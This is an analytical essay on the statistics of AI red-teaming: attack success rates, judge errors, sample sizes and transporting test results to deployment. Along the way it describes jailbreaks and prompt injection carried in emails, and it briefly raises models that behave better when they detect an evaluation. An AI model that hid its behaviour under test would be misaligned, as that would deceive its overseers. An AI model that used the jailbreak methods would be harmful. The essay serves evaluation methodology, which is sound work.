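# From red-team findings to deployment policy: can deliberately chosen test prompts speak for all users?

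## Red-team tests, real users and the decisions between them

Red-teaming means testing an AI model with inputs chosen to make it fail. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, red-team a model before release, and the results help them decide whether to release it, with which protections, and to whom. That decision affects everyone who uses the model, but the test prompts are mostly hostile or difficult, and most of what users type is neither. How far the results can guide the decision is largely a statistical question, and the answer depends on what the testers want to learn.

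### What a red team does

The term "red-teaming" comes from military war games, in which American "blue teams" fought enemy "red teams". Computer security borrowed it for exercises in which skilled attackers try to break into a particular system, and AI developers took it from there. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, described the practice in 2025 after a workshop with people from universities, government and companies. Participants generally agreed that AI red-teaming involves adversarial methods and that nobody had yet established best practices for it. Some practitioners also use the term for safety testing that doesn't imitate an attacker. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) defines it more narrowly, as systematic, strategic attempts to make a model violate its developer's goals or policy.

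In a typical exercise, testers get a list of things the model must not do and repeatedly try to make it do them, changing tactics when one fails. Some attackers are themselves models. For its safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI assembled a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's training to refuse. Attacker models had written these prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. A judge, typically another language model or a set of rules, then marks each response.

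The usual summary of a red-team test is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that the judge counts as successful. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter that treats red-teaming as measurement, presents this rate as an estimate of an estimand, the exact quantity in a stated population that a measurement is meant to estimate. Stating the estimand requires specifying what counts as success, which distribution the attack goals come from, and what the attacker may do. Small changes to these choices can change the rate greatly. Suppose an attack works on 1% of single tries. If the testers sample 392 responses to each prompt and count a success whenever any of them is harmful, the rate becomes 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%, for the same model and prompts.

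A harm rate is a broader measure. It is the share of a model's responses that a specified judge marks as harmful, given a specified mix of prompts. The prompts need not be attacks, so a model has a harm rate even on ordinary requests, such as those for recipes.

Test prompts are drawn from the test distribution, Q, while the prompts that real users send after release follow the deployment distribution, P. Red-teamers make Q differ from P on purpose, mainly because the worst failures are rare. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), which describes a way to test a new model on past user conversations, gives the example of a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A random sample of a million would have about a one-in-ten chance of containing it. Another reason is that easy prompts can't distinguish between models that all handle them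 well. OpenAI had this problem with its older safety benchmarks, and built their replacements around cases that its existing models still got wrong.

The company warns in the system card that error rates on these harder benchmarks do not represent average traffic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues call such prompts "a deliberately distorted slice of possible inputs" in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the research paper behind OpenAI's method. The distortion makes the tests more sensitive to rare failures, but nobody can tell from the results how often users will encounter them.

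### Deployment policies

A deployment policy is a rule that determines whether a model or safeguard goes live, and for which users or requests. The simplest version is a yes-or-no decision on release. Hale (2026) reported such a decision about GPT-6.1 in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*.

Many rules are finer than that. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model under two names. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to all users, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes a rule that sent queries on some topics to a less capable model. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes affected harmless requests. According to OpenAI's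 *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the model can refuse more readily when the company has flagged a user as potentially high-risk.

The treatment, a term from medical trials, is the model version or safeguard whose effect the testers want to know. Testers can easily test the wrong one. Wang and colleagues separate the model from the product built on it, and both from the surrounding system, which includes monitoring and the staff who run it. OpenAI ran its difficult benchmarks on GPT-6 Astra without system-level safeguards to check the model's own behaviour. This check is sensible, but users get the model and the safeguards together.

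Every type of policy affects people with no hostile intent. A test set containing only attacks cannot measure wrongful refusals, in which the model or a safeguard blocks a legitimate request.

### Four goals for one test

Williams and colleagues name two intertwined goals of pre-release testing. One is to stress-test the model in situations that users will almost never produce. The other is to characterise its misbehaviour, including how often it will occur after release. It helps test designers to divide the work further into four tasks, which are finding a failure, comparing two treatments on the test set, estimating a rate among users, and choosing a policy for all users.

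A tester looking for a failure needs only one example of the bad behaviour, however it is produced. Comparing two treatments requires testing both on the same prompts with the same judge. For this reason, CSET suggests that an exercise on a model's guardrails should perhaps always include an unguarded version. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes work with both goals. Testers examined variants of a single OpenAI model with different safeguards. An early variant, running without its external biological filters, rarely refused requests on a benchmark about evading screening. After the testers reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. Variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout.

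An estimate of the harm rate among users depends on how many of them would ever send such a request, but nothing in that episode does. Wang and colleagues list the number of malicious users among the things to establish before calling an attack scenario realistic, and a red-team transcript doesn't show this number.

To choose a policy, a developer needs to know how the consequences of the candidate policies would differ over P, and to decide which consequences count. An accurate rate is not always necessary. If a safeguard reduced harm in every class of request and had no downsides, the developer should switch it on whether the true rate was 5 or 500 per 100,000. A bad choice is usually measured by its regret, which is how much greater the loss is under the chosen policy than under the policy that would have been best had the developer known the truth.

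Efficiency means learning a given amount from fewer prompts, so it depends on which of these goals a test design serves. A design that is more efficient than another for one goal can be less efficient for a different goal.

### A running example

In this hypothetical example with made-up figures, a chatbot receives ordinary requests (a recipe, a spreadsheet formula), sensitive ones (a question about drug doses) and hostile ones (an attempt to extract forbidden help). Testers divide prompts into these three groups, called strata, before sampling. The developer is considering a safeguard and has a red-team set of 1,000 prompts, 200 sensitive and 800 hostile.

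| Class of request | Share of user traffic (P) | Share of red-team set (Q) | Harm rate without safeguard | Harm rate with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97% | 0% | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| Sensitive | 2.9% | 20% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Hostile | 0.1% | 80% | 20% | 2% |

Multiplying the number of requests in each class by that class's harm rate gives the expected number of harmful responses. Without the safeguard, for instance, the 800 hostile test prompts yield 160 harmful responses, while the 100 hostile requests among 100,000 user requests yield 20.

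| Expected harmful responses | Per 1,000 test prompts, without | Per 1,000 test prompts, with | Per 100,000 user requests, without | Per 100,000 user requests, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Sensitive | 1 | 0.8 | 14.5 | 11.6 |
| Hostile | 160 | 16 | 20 | 2 |
| All | 161 | 16.8 | 35.5 | 14.6 |

On the test set, the harm rate falls from 16.1% to 1.7%, a cut of about 90%. Among users, it falls from 35.5 to 14.6 per 100,000 requests, a cut of about 59%. Both figures are correct, and a larger red-team set with the same mix of prompts would not bring them closer together.

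The safeguard's overall cut in harm differs between the test set and real users because the class of request is an effect modifier, a feature of the user or prompt that changes the size of a treatment's effect. The safeguard removes 90% of the harm from hostile requests, 20% of the harm from sensitive ones and none from ordinary ones. The overall cut is the average of these figures, weighted by each class's share of the original harm. Hostile requests produced over 99% of that harm on the test set but only 56% among users. With the safeguard on, hostile prompts still account for 95% of the failures in the test set, so a team that had only the test results would keep working on attackers. Among users, however, sensitive requests cause four-fifths of the remaining harm.

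Using results from one population to infer a quantity in another is called transport. No single conversion factor works here, because the test-set rate is about 450 times the user rate without the safeguard and about 115 times with it. A better method gives each prompt an importance weight, which is its probability in deployment divided by its probability in the test. If prompts within a class are alike, a hostile one gets a weight of 0.001/0.8, or 0.00125, and a sensitive one gets 0.029/0.2, or 0.145. The weight is undefined for an ordinary prompt, because its probability in the test is zero. Ordinary prompts lie outside the support of Q, the set of prompts that Q can produce, and reweighting works only where the test covers what users send. Ordinary requests add just one harmful response per 100,000 in this example, but the red team could not have learnt that from its own results.

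The example also assumes that the judge makes no mistakes, though mistakes would distort the figure for users more than the test-set figure. In the standard formula, given by Stanford AIMS Lab, the measured rate equals the true rate times the share of harmful responses the judge catches, plus the harmless share times the false-alarm rate. If the judge catches every harmful response and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, the test-set figure without the safeguard rises only from 16.1% to 16.9%. The figure for users rises from 35.5 to about 1,035 per 100,000, and nearly all of those are false alarms.

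The red-team set is far better than random sampling at finding failures. Its 1,000 prompts are expected to produce 161 failures, while 1,000 randomly drawn user requests would produce about a third of one. Random sampling would need some 454,000 requests to match the red-team set. The set's failure rate is, however, a very poor direct estimate of the rate among users, because four-fifths of its prompts belong to a class that makes up a thousandth of traffic. A random sample of 1,000 also estimates the user rate poorly, since around 70% of such samples would contain no failures and so suggest a rate of zero. But random sampling does not systematically over-represent attackers, and its error shrinks as the sample grows.

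The red team's prompts are skewed entirely by selection, the decision about which prompts, users or groups enter the test. Purposive selection means choosing them deliberately for their known features rather than at random. Assignment is the separate decision about which treatment each selected prompt, user or tester receives. A red team can pick all 1,000 prompts by hand and still randomly decide which go to the safeguarded version, or send every prompt to both versions. Either way, the comparison on the test set is fair, and the 90% is a sound estimate of the safeguard's effect on that mix of prompts.

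If harmful responses are the only loss, switching the safeguard on is the better policy on both the test-set and the user figures. Leaving it off would mean a regret of about 21 harmful responses per 100,000 user requests. On the test set, the safeguard prevents 144 harmful responses per 1,000 requests. A developer who also counts wrongful refusals has to weigh them against the benefit among users, which is nearly 700 times smaller per request than the benefit on the test set.

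## What a red-team result is evidence of

A single harmful response, if testers can reproduce it, shows that a model can fail in that way. A claim about how often the failure occurs has no definite meaning until someone states which population of prompts it covers. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) accept red-teaming that only looks for examples as a type of "existence proof", but object to how researchers and developers use attack success rates to rank models and attacks, because the rates often can't support the ranking.

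### The attack success rate as an estimate

The estimand in Chouldechova and colleagues' account includes a success criterion, a distribution over attack goals, conditions on the attacker, and a rule for aggregating the outcomes of many attempts into one verdict per goal (obtaining a phishing website, for example). In practice, a judge stands in for the success criterion and a finite list of prompts stands in for the distribution over goals, and either can be a poor substitute.

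On this account, two rates are safe to compare if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing and each rate accurately measures its own probability. Some published red-team comparisons make much the same mistake as assessing a new drug by comparing two-year survival among its users with three-year survival on the old treatment.

The success criterion alone can decide whether a test found anything. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes an outside team, Trajectory Labs, that tried to obtain working software exploits despite the model's safeguards and reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and classed one as permitted use. In four of the other ten sessions, the testers obtained a working exploit, but only with help from a second, weaker model. The total is therefore zero if Fable 5.1 has to produce the exploit alone, and four if help from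 the second model is allowed.

Badly chosen goals can inflate a success rate just as easily. In a large comparison of jailbreaks, Chu and colleagues (2024) reported success rates above 80% against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on prompts about political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten prompts in that category and found that only one would clearly breach OpenAI's policy if the model complied, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. Comparisons between risk categories have a related weakness. Nobody calibrates the difficulty of the prompts, so a higher rate in one category may only mean that its prompts were easier. The comparison becomes meaningful if the prompts in each category reflect the harmful requests that users actually send.

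The conditions an attacker works under matter at least as much. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, about 0.05% of direct attacks by users succeeded, compared with 3.77% of attacks contained in material the model was processing, such as an email. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that these percentages describe OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use.

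### How repeated tries change the rate

Many published attack success rates measure the share of goals achieved rather than the share of attempts that work, and testers may make hundreds of attempts at each goal. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working, 392 independent attempts have about a 98% chance of producing at least one success. Huang and colleagues (2023) reported 89% success for their own method and 31% for a rival. They collected 392 responses to each prompt with their own method and scored the one that looked most harmful, but they scored only a single response for the rival. Because of this difference, the two figures can't show which method is better.

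Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how much repetition alone raises the success rate. They took 160 unmodified prompts from Chu and colleagues' study, collected 50 responses to each from Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model, and counted a prompt as successful if any response was harmful. By that measure, 83% of the prompts succeeded. Chu and colleagues had found a rate of 31% with one response per prompt, and their most successful jailbreak had reached 88%. The two teams used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but repetition could account for much of the jailbreak's apparent advantage.

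The step from 1% to 98% assumes that the tries are independent and that every prompt is equally likely to work. Suppose a model fails on 20% of single tries. If every prompt has a 20% chance of working on each try, nearly all of them will work at least once in 50 tries. If a fifth of the prompts always work and the rest never do, the rate will still be 20% after 50 tries. We can't tell these two cases apart from the single-try average.

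Real systems fall in between. According to VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in one setting, without safeguards, succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the rate would have passed 78.6% by the eighth attempt, so some test cases must have been much more resistant than others. In a coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. Publishing success rates for several numbers of attempts avoids the need to extrapolate from one. Anthropic does this for Fable 5.1, which on an outside benchmark had a success rate of 0.1% after one attempt, 0.7% after 10 and 1.0% after 15. The rates after more attempts are more relevant to someone worried about a persistent attacker.

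### Errors by the judge

Even when goals, conditions and aggregation are identical, a judge's errors can make two equally safe systems appear different. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time against both systems, and the judge classifies about 80% of each system's responses correctly. On system A, it catches 76% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 16% of harmless ones, so the measured attack success rate is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5, or 0.46. On system B, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the measured rate is 0.60.

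Testers who know these error rates can undo the distortion. The standard correction, given in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), subtracts the false-alarm rate from the measured rate, then divides by the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate. This gives (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16) = 0.50 for system A and (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.50 for system B. The correction needs error rates measured against human labels for each system. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), it also becomes unstable when the judge flags harmless responses almost as often as harmful ones, because the divisor is then close to zero.

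Some judges are about that bad on red-team material. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) collected 6,642 human labels on responses from four open models under attack. On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless responses, four published judges did only slightly better than chance on average. One judge was 45% accurate on one model's responses to plain harmful requests and 58% accurate on another's. In one comparison, the attack with the highest raw success rate had the lowest after the researchers adjusted for false alarms. However, they labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged. This left out most of the obvious refusals, so the four judges may do better on a complete test. It also means the study can't show how many harmful responses the flagging judge missed.

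### What a clean test is worth

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how reassuring it should be when a test finds no failures. If a model has a harm rate of p on some population of prompts, and a test draws n of them independently, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful prompts, contains 520 prompts. A model with a true harm rate of 0.1% would have a 59% chance (0.999⁵²⁰) of passing a test of that size without a failure.

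The same formula gives an upper bound on the harm rate. Setting (1 − p)⁵²⁰ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives 0.57%, or one in 174. A model with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of a clean result, so testers can report with 95% confidence that the rate on such prompts is below 0.57%.

Developers don't always report such a bound. Anthropic reports a harmless rate of 99.67%, plus or minus 0.66 points, for Claude Mythos 5.1 on 300 harmful election-related prompts. It gives no margin of error for four other Claude models that scored 100%. By Kaur's formula, a perfect score on 300 independent prompts is compatible with a harm rate of up to 1%.

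The 200 sensitive prompts in the hypothetical chatbot example are an even smaller sample. With the safeguard on, sensitive prompts cause harm 0.4% of the time, so the red team would have a 45% chance of seeing no failures among the 200, even though this class causes most of the remaining harm among users.

All these figures assume that the judge misses nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that carry out transactions, examined a judge that detected only about a fifth of the known defect patterns, and concluded that a near-zero flag rate is uninformative about the true defect rate. If a judge caught a fifth of harmful responses and never raised a false alarm, the upper bound from 520 clean prompts would rise from 0.57% to about 2.9%.

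To work out how far a clean result should change anyone's mind, Kaur uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the model is dangerous divided by its probability if the model is acceptable. Multiplying the odds of danger before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. Kaur takes the dangerous model to have a harm rate of p and the acceptable one half that, because safety reports most commonly claim a 50% reduction. The likelihood ratio for zero failures is then

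[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

Finding no harm in a fixed number of prompts reveals less when the harm is rarer. If 520 prompts produce no harmful response, that result is 0.77 times as likely at a harm rate of 0.1% as at half that rate. Someone who had thought the two rates equally likely would lower the probability of the higher one from 50% to 44%. When the higher rate is 1%, the ratio is 0.07, and the probability falls to 7%.

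When p is 0.1%, one failure in 520 prompts is more informative than no failures, since it multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by 1.54. When p is 1%, a single failure counts in the model's favour, because the worse model would fail about five times on average and the better one between two and three times. These ratios concern only how often the model fails. One reproduced failure nearly settles whether it can fail at all, while a test with no failures barely changes the odds if the failure is rare.

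How small the likelihood ratio must be before release depends on how much worse it is to release a dangerous model than to needlessly delay an acceptable one. If it is L times as bad, release has the lower expected harm when the odds of danger are below 1/L, so the likelihood ratio must be no greater than 1 / (L × the odds before the test). For example, if a bad release is 100 times as bad as a needless delay and the odds of danger are even before the test, the test must reduce those odds by a factor of 100. Kaur's sample sizes for this and other standards follow.

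| Clean prompts needed to | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | p = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of danger | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Give a model with harm rate p under a 5% chance of passing | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cut the odds of danger tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds of danger a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

If other evidence already put the odds of danger at one to ten, a developer would need only the tenfold cut. Kaur assumes that budgets limit testing to 100,000 independent prompts in practice. With that many, a clean result can't halve the odds if p is below about 0.0014%. The table also depends on comparing failure rates of p and half of p, which are hard to tell apart. If the acceptable model almost never failed, a hundredfold cut at p = 1% would take about 460 prompts instead of 915.

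Comparing two versions takes more data than certifying one. Kaur calculates that testers need about 3,700 prompts per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, if the results for the two versions are independent. With 520 prompts per version, the chance is 23%.

### What counts as one trial

The sample sizes in the table count independent trials. When prompts come from a fixed list, each one can be a trial. But if a tester sends a hundred prompts, choosing each based on the last reply, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial because the attempts depend on one another. A poor starting idea, for example, may weaken all hundred. A second trial requires running the whole campaign again with a different tester or random seed, carrying nothing over from the first.

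The choice of what counts as one trial can change the upper bound enormously. Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests without getting a working exploit from that model alone. If those requests were independent trials, the upper bound on the success rate per request would be 0.05%. If the whole effort was one failed campaign, the same formula gives an upper bound of 95% on another campaign's chance of success. The work covered several separate tasks, so one trial is probably too low a count, but 6,500 is far too high. Anthropic's own automated attacker can make up to 400 calls to the model, and the company ran the evaluation eight times per model. Those runs are much closer to independent trials than the calls within them.

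A single campaign can still provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts if it discriminates well between dangerous and acceptable models. Suppose that a campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against the model being tested, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, which cuts the odds of danger ninefold. A fixed test comparing harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05% would need about 4,400 clean prompts to do as much. If the campaign instead succeeded against 90% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable ones, five independent failures would provide slightly less evidence than one failure of the first campaign. If it succeeded equally often against both, a failure would not change the odds. These percentages are Kaur's illustrations, but they show why a high attack success rate is not enough to make a campaign informative. A lenient judge, or goals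 that any helpful model would meet, can raise the rate against safe and unsafe models alike.

A red-team campaign's ability to distinguish dangerous models from acceptable ones is hard to measure. Testers can estimate its success rate against dangerous models by running it on a reference model known to have the harmful capability. The unguarded version that CSET suggests including could serve as that reference. Kaur finds that laboratories often build such models but almost never report the resulting rate. The success rate against acceptable models is harder to obtain because someone must first establish that a model is acceptable. If the model under test also behaves better whenever it detects an evaluation, results from the reference model will overstate how well the campaign distinguishes between the two.

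Writers of fixed lists often produce many prompts from a few templates, and a model tends to handle similar prompts in the same way. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between results within it. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. That is roughly half the 299 independent prompts needed to give a model with a 1% harm rate less than a 5% chance of passing. The correction is approximate, and Kaur recommends modelling the clustering directly when calculating a bound.

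Measured correlations can be much higher than 0.1. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark for industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule, and the correlation within a rule averages 0.9. Its effective sample is about 130 questions, a fortieth of the actual number and too few to separate three leading models. Repeating prompts has a similar effect. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention, gave 120 prompts to four models five times each, and the 2,400 responses carried about as much information as 407 independent ones. Neither study is a red-team test, but red-teamers repeat prompts too. Anthropic ran 61 malicious coding requests 10 times each, and the 610 responses carry as much information as anywhere from 61 to 610 independent ones, depending on how consistently the model treats each request. When every model answers the same prompts,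 however, clustering makes comparisons between models more precise, as *Who Gets Named* notes.

Published results often omit the information needed for these corrections. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reports that four of 328 prompts led to a response worse than a standard refusal. Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and didn't publish how many of the 1,640 responses were bad, so readers can't calculate the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience. In nine disclosures from AI developers, Kaur found only one result with an exact numerator and denominator for a harm rate, and none with enough information to correct for clustering.

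Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics of zero counts dates from 1983 and that the harm rates are assumptions, because developers publish few real ones. Kaur leaves open whether adaptive methods could find rare failures in far fewer trials than the formula requires. If they could, the conclusion that rare harms need enormous tests would weaken.

Any margin of error also depends on which prompts the result is supposed to cover. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy across a wider population of similar ones. Accuracy across the wider population is more uncertain, because the fixed set could have contained other questions. *New Report*, the summary of that work by NIST, the US standards agency, notes that two models may differ significantly on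 the fixed set but not across the wider population.

Even that wider population contains only questions similar to those in the test. Similarly, a clean result on prompts drawn from Q puts an upper bound on the harm rate under Q, but it does not bound the rate under P without an assumption connecting the two.

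## When a rate can be carried from test prompts to users

The usual way to connect Q and P is to assume that prompts of the same type fail equally often in the test and in real use. The test then gives a harm rate for each type, user traffic gives the share of each type, and the two combine like this, where t runs over the types:

harm rate among users = Σₜ (share of t in user traffic) × (harm rate within t)

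For the hypothetical chatbot without its safeguard, the sum is 0.97 × 0.001% + 0.029 × 0.5% + 0.001 × 20% = 0.0355%, or the 35.5 harmful responses per 100,000 requests given earlier. The sum doesn't depend on the mix of prompts in the red-team set, so a developer could double the number of hostile test prompts and get the same answer, apart from sampling error.

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, call this a transport formula. Their example is a trial in Los Angeles whose results a researcher wants to apply to New York, where people are older on average. The researcher takes the effect for each age group from Los Angeles and averages these effects using New York's age distribution. Demographers have done similar arithmetic, called "standardisation", for about a century. The harder task is to justify the assumption that the effect at a given age is the same in both cities.

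### What the formula assumes

Applied to red-teaming, the formula has four premises:

1. Stability: prompts of a given type have the same harm rate in the test and in deployment.
2. Coverage: the test includes every type of prompt that users send.
3. Complete types: the types capture every feature that affects the harm rate and is more common in one population than in the other. To carry over only a safeguard's effect, they need to capture only the effect modifiers.
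4. Known shares: the developer knows what share of deployment traffic each type makes up.

Stability and complete types usually fail together. If the deployed system runs with the same settings as the tested one and receives exactly the same input, including the developer's hidden instructions and the earlier conversation, its chance of giving a harmful response is the same whoever typed the prompt. So if a type's harm rate differs between test and deployment, either the system has changed or the type lumps together inputs that the model responds to differently.

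A developer could make stability almost automatic by treating every distinct input as its own type, but coverage would then fail, since hardly any user will send an input identical to one in the test. A test can easily cover broad types such as "hostile", but stability can then fail because each type mixes prompts with very different harm rates. Any choice of types is therefore a compromise between stability and coverage.

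Medical and social researchers have a similar problem, because people who join a trial differ from those who would get the treatment later. In *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population*, Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues (2018) consider the common case where researchers know both groups' background characteristics but have outcomes only for the participants. Random assignment does not guarantee two of their conditions. Participants and non-participants with the same characteristics must have the same average outcome under each treatment, and every relevant combination of characteristics in the target population must have some chance of appearing in the trial.

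Dahabreh and colleagues call the requirement of equal outcomes strong and untestable. *Sensitivity analysis using bias functions for studies extending inferences* (2019) says researchers can in principle check the requirement about characteristics against data. Similarly, in red-teaming, a developer can search user traffic for prompt types missing from the test, but the test results alone can't show that users' prompts of a given type cause failures at the same rate as the testers' prompts.

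*Using Survey Data to Obtain More Representative Site Samples for Impact Studies* (Olsen, 2022) cites work by Elizabeth Stuart, Elizabeth Tipton and others, who found that education trials over-represent larger, more urban and more disadvantaged school districts when researchers choose sites for convenience. In one case, a federal reading programme had a significantly smaller average effect in purposive samples of districts than across all the districts that received its funding. The error runs the other way for the hypothetical safeguard, which looks better on the test set than among users. The direction depends on whether the sample over-represents units on which the treatment works well.

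Types can also mislead when they are only stand-ins for the features that matter. In a variation on the Los Angeles example, Pearl and Bareinboim suppose that researchers record people's language skills but not their ages. Language skills don't affect the outcome, but they tend to go with age, which does. The Los Angeles result applies unchanged if New Yorkers are the same age as people in Los Angeles and learn the skills younger, but it may be badly wrong if their skills differ because their ages do. The recorded data can look identical in both cases, so no statistical analysis of the data can show which is true.

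The topic of a prompt is often this kind of stand-in. A question about drug doses might come from a nurse or from someone planning a poisoning, and the two are likely to word it differently and ask different follow-up questions. If a red team writes most of its dose questions as a poisoner would, its harm rate for "sensitive" prompts may not apply to nurses.

### Deaton and Cartwright's objection

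Deaton and Cartwright (2018) argue that we shouldn't expect a trial result to hold elsewhere by default. A cause usually needs other conditions, which they call support factors, to produce its effect. For example, a television left on can burn down a house, but only with something like faulty wiring and tinder nearby. A treatment's average effect therefore depends on how common its support factors are, which varies from place to place. They cite 29 estimates of how conditional cash payments to families affect school attendance, ranging from a fall of 8 percentage points to a rise of 38.

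Getting the same result in repeated trials doesn't establish that it will hold elsewhere. Deaton and Cartwright illustrate this with Bertrand Russell's story of a chicken that expects food whenever the farmer appears because he has fed her every morning, until he wrings her neck on Christmas morning. Similarly, a long run of clean red-team results on similar prompts doesn't establish that the model will respond safely to different ones.

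Reweighting can correct for differences in support factors, but Deaton and Cartwright think its requirements often can't be met. The weights must use all the genuine support factors and nothing else, those factors must be present in both settings, and the same causal relationship must govern both. Anyone who knew all this would already have a complete and correct account of the causes. Randomised trials are attractive because they don't require such an account, but Deaton and Cartwright argue that researchers lose this advantage when they try to apply the result elsewhere. They make the same complaint about Pearl and Bareinboim's more general methods.

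In *Challenging the Hegemony of Randomized Controlled Trials*, Pearl (2018) replied that the new assumptions are easier to defend than the ones randomisation removes. Researchers may have no idea why patients choose a treatment, but they have some control over how people enter a trial. Pearl also pointed to proofs that his theory identifies the minimum assumptions needed to transport a result, so a critic can't dismiss them as too strong without supplying others.

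In their rejoinder, *Reflections on Randomized Control Trials* (2018), Deaton and Cartwright recommend Pearl and Bareinboim's work, with caveats. In that work, researchers use diagrams to mark each mechanism that might differ between two populations. One caveat is that leaving a mechanism unmarked assumes it is the same in both, so researchers also need to know how the populations are alike. Pearl and Bareinboim's theorems list the facts that must hold for a result to carry over, but researchers still need grounds for believing those facts, which Deaton and Cartwright expect to come from many kinds of evidence.

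Pearl's reply is stronger for red-teaming than for medicine. A red team controls and can record which prompts enter the test, whereas patients can decline to take part in a trial. It can also test the same model that users will get, so the requirement of a common causal relationship is easier to meet than it is between two countries. The rejoinder still applies to anything the red team didn't record. Testers may not know which features of their hostile prompts made the model fail, or how often users' prompts share those features.

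### Types missing from the test

The hypothetical red-team set omits the ordinary requests that make up 97% of traffic, so coverage fails. The harm rate for those requests would have to come from other evidence.

Kaur shows how large the error could be in principle. Suppose all the harm occurs on prompts that make up nearly all user traffic but that the test almost never draws. The test will then almost always find no harm, however high the harm rate among users. It is hard to believe that a chatbot would give harmful answers to almost every recipe request, but that doubt comes from experience with other chatbots, not from the test.

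A smaller version of the problem is easier to imagine. If one ordinary request in a thousand is in a language that the safety training neglected, and the model answers 10% of those requests harmfully, users will receive about 10 extra harmful responses per 100,000 requests that the red team would not see. That would add more than a quarter to the total of 35.5.

Kaur also measured how much two widely used benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, resemble real user queries. HarmBench is an adversarial benchmark of 400 prompts. The 9,089 user queries came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. One measure of similarity used shared words, giving more weight to distinctive ones. The other used a neural network that represents sentences with similar meanings by similar numbers.

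| Average similarity | By shared words | By meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Between prompts within the benchmarks | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Between benchmark prompts and user queries | 0.057 | 0.055 |

By either measure, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the user queries. On a separate measure of distance, the two benchmarks were at least about as far from each other as from the user queries. Kaur still describes the benchmarks as sampling a narrow and partly redundant region of adversarial prompts, so using both would not approximate user traffic.

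Kaur acknowledges that the comparison is limited because the 9,089 queries represent ordinary use, while real traffic also includes deliberate attacks. An adversarial benchmark could differ greatly from ordinary requests and still resemble real attacks, as its designers intend. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle whether it does, and thinks building one should take priority over enlarging existing benchmarks.

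Average similarity is also a rough guide to coverage. Prompts with no words in common can have the same harm rate, and a collection can resemble another on average while lacking a rare and dangerous type of prompt. Kaur's figures are a good reason not to assume coverage, but they don't measure how wrong a harm rate would be if it were carried over from test prompts to users.

### Harm rates that change after the test

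Stanford AIMS Lab's *Intervention*, another chapter of its textbook on AI measurement, distinguishes two kinds of change between a benchmark and deployment. In covariate shift, the mix of items changes but the model's response to any given item stays the same. Reweighting can correct for this. In concept drift, the relationship between items and responses changes. Reweighting can't correct for that, so the evaluator must model the change or collect new data from the target setting. Retraining a model or changing the template around each user's words can cause concept drift. A developer who changes a model after red-teaming it therefore can't assume that the earlier within-type rates apply to the released version.

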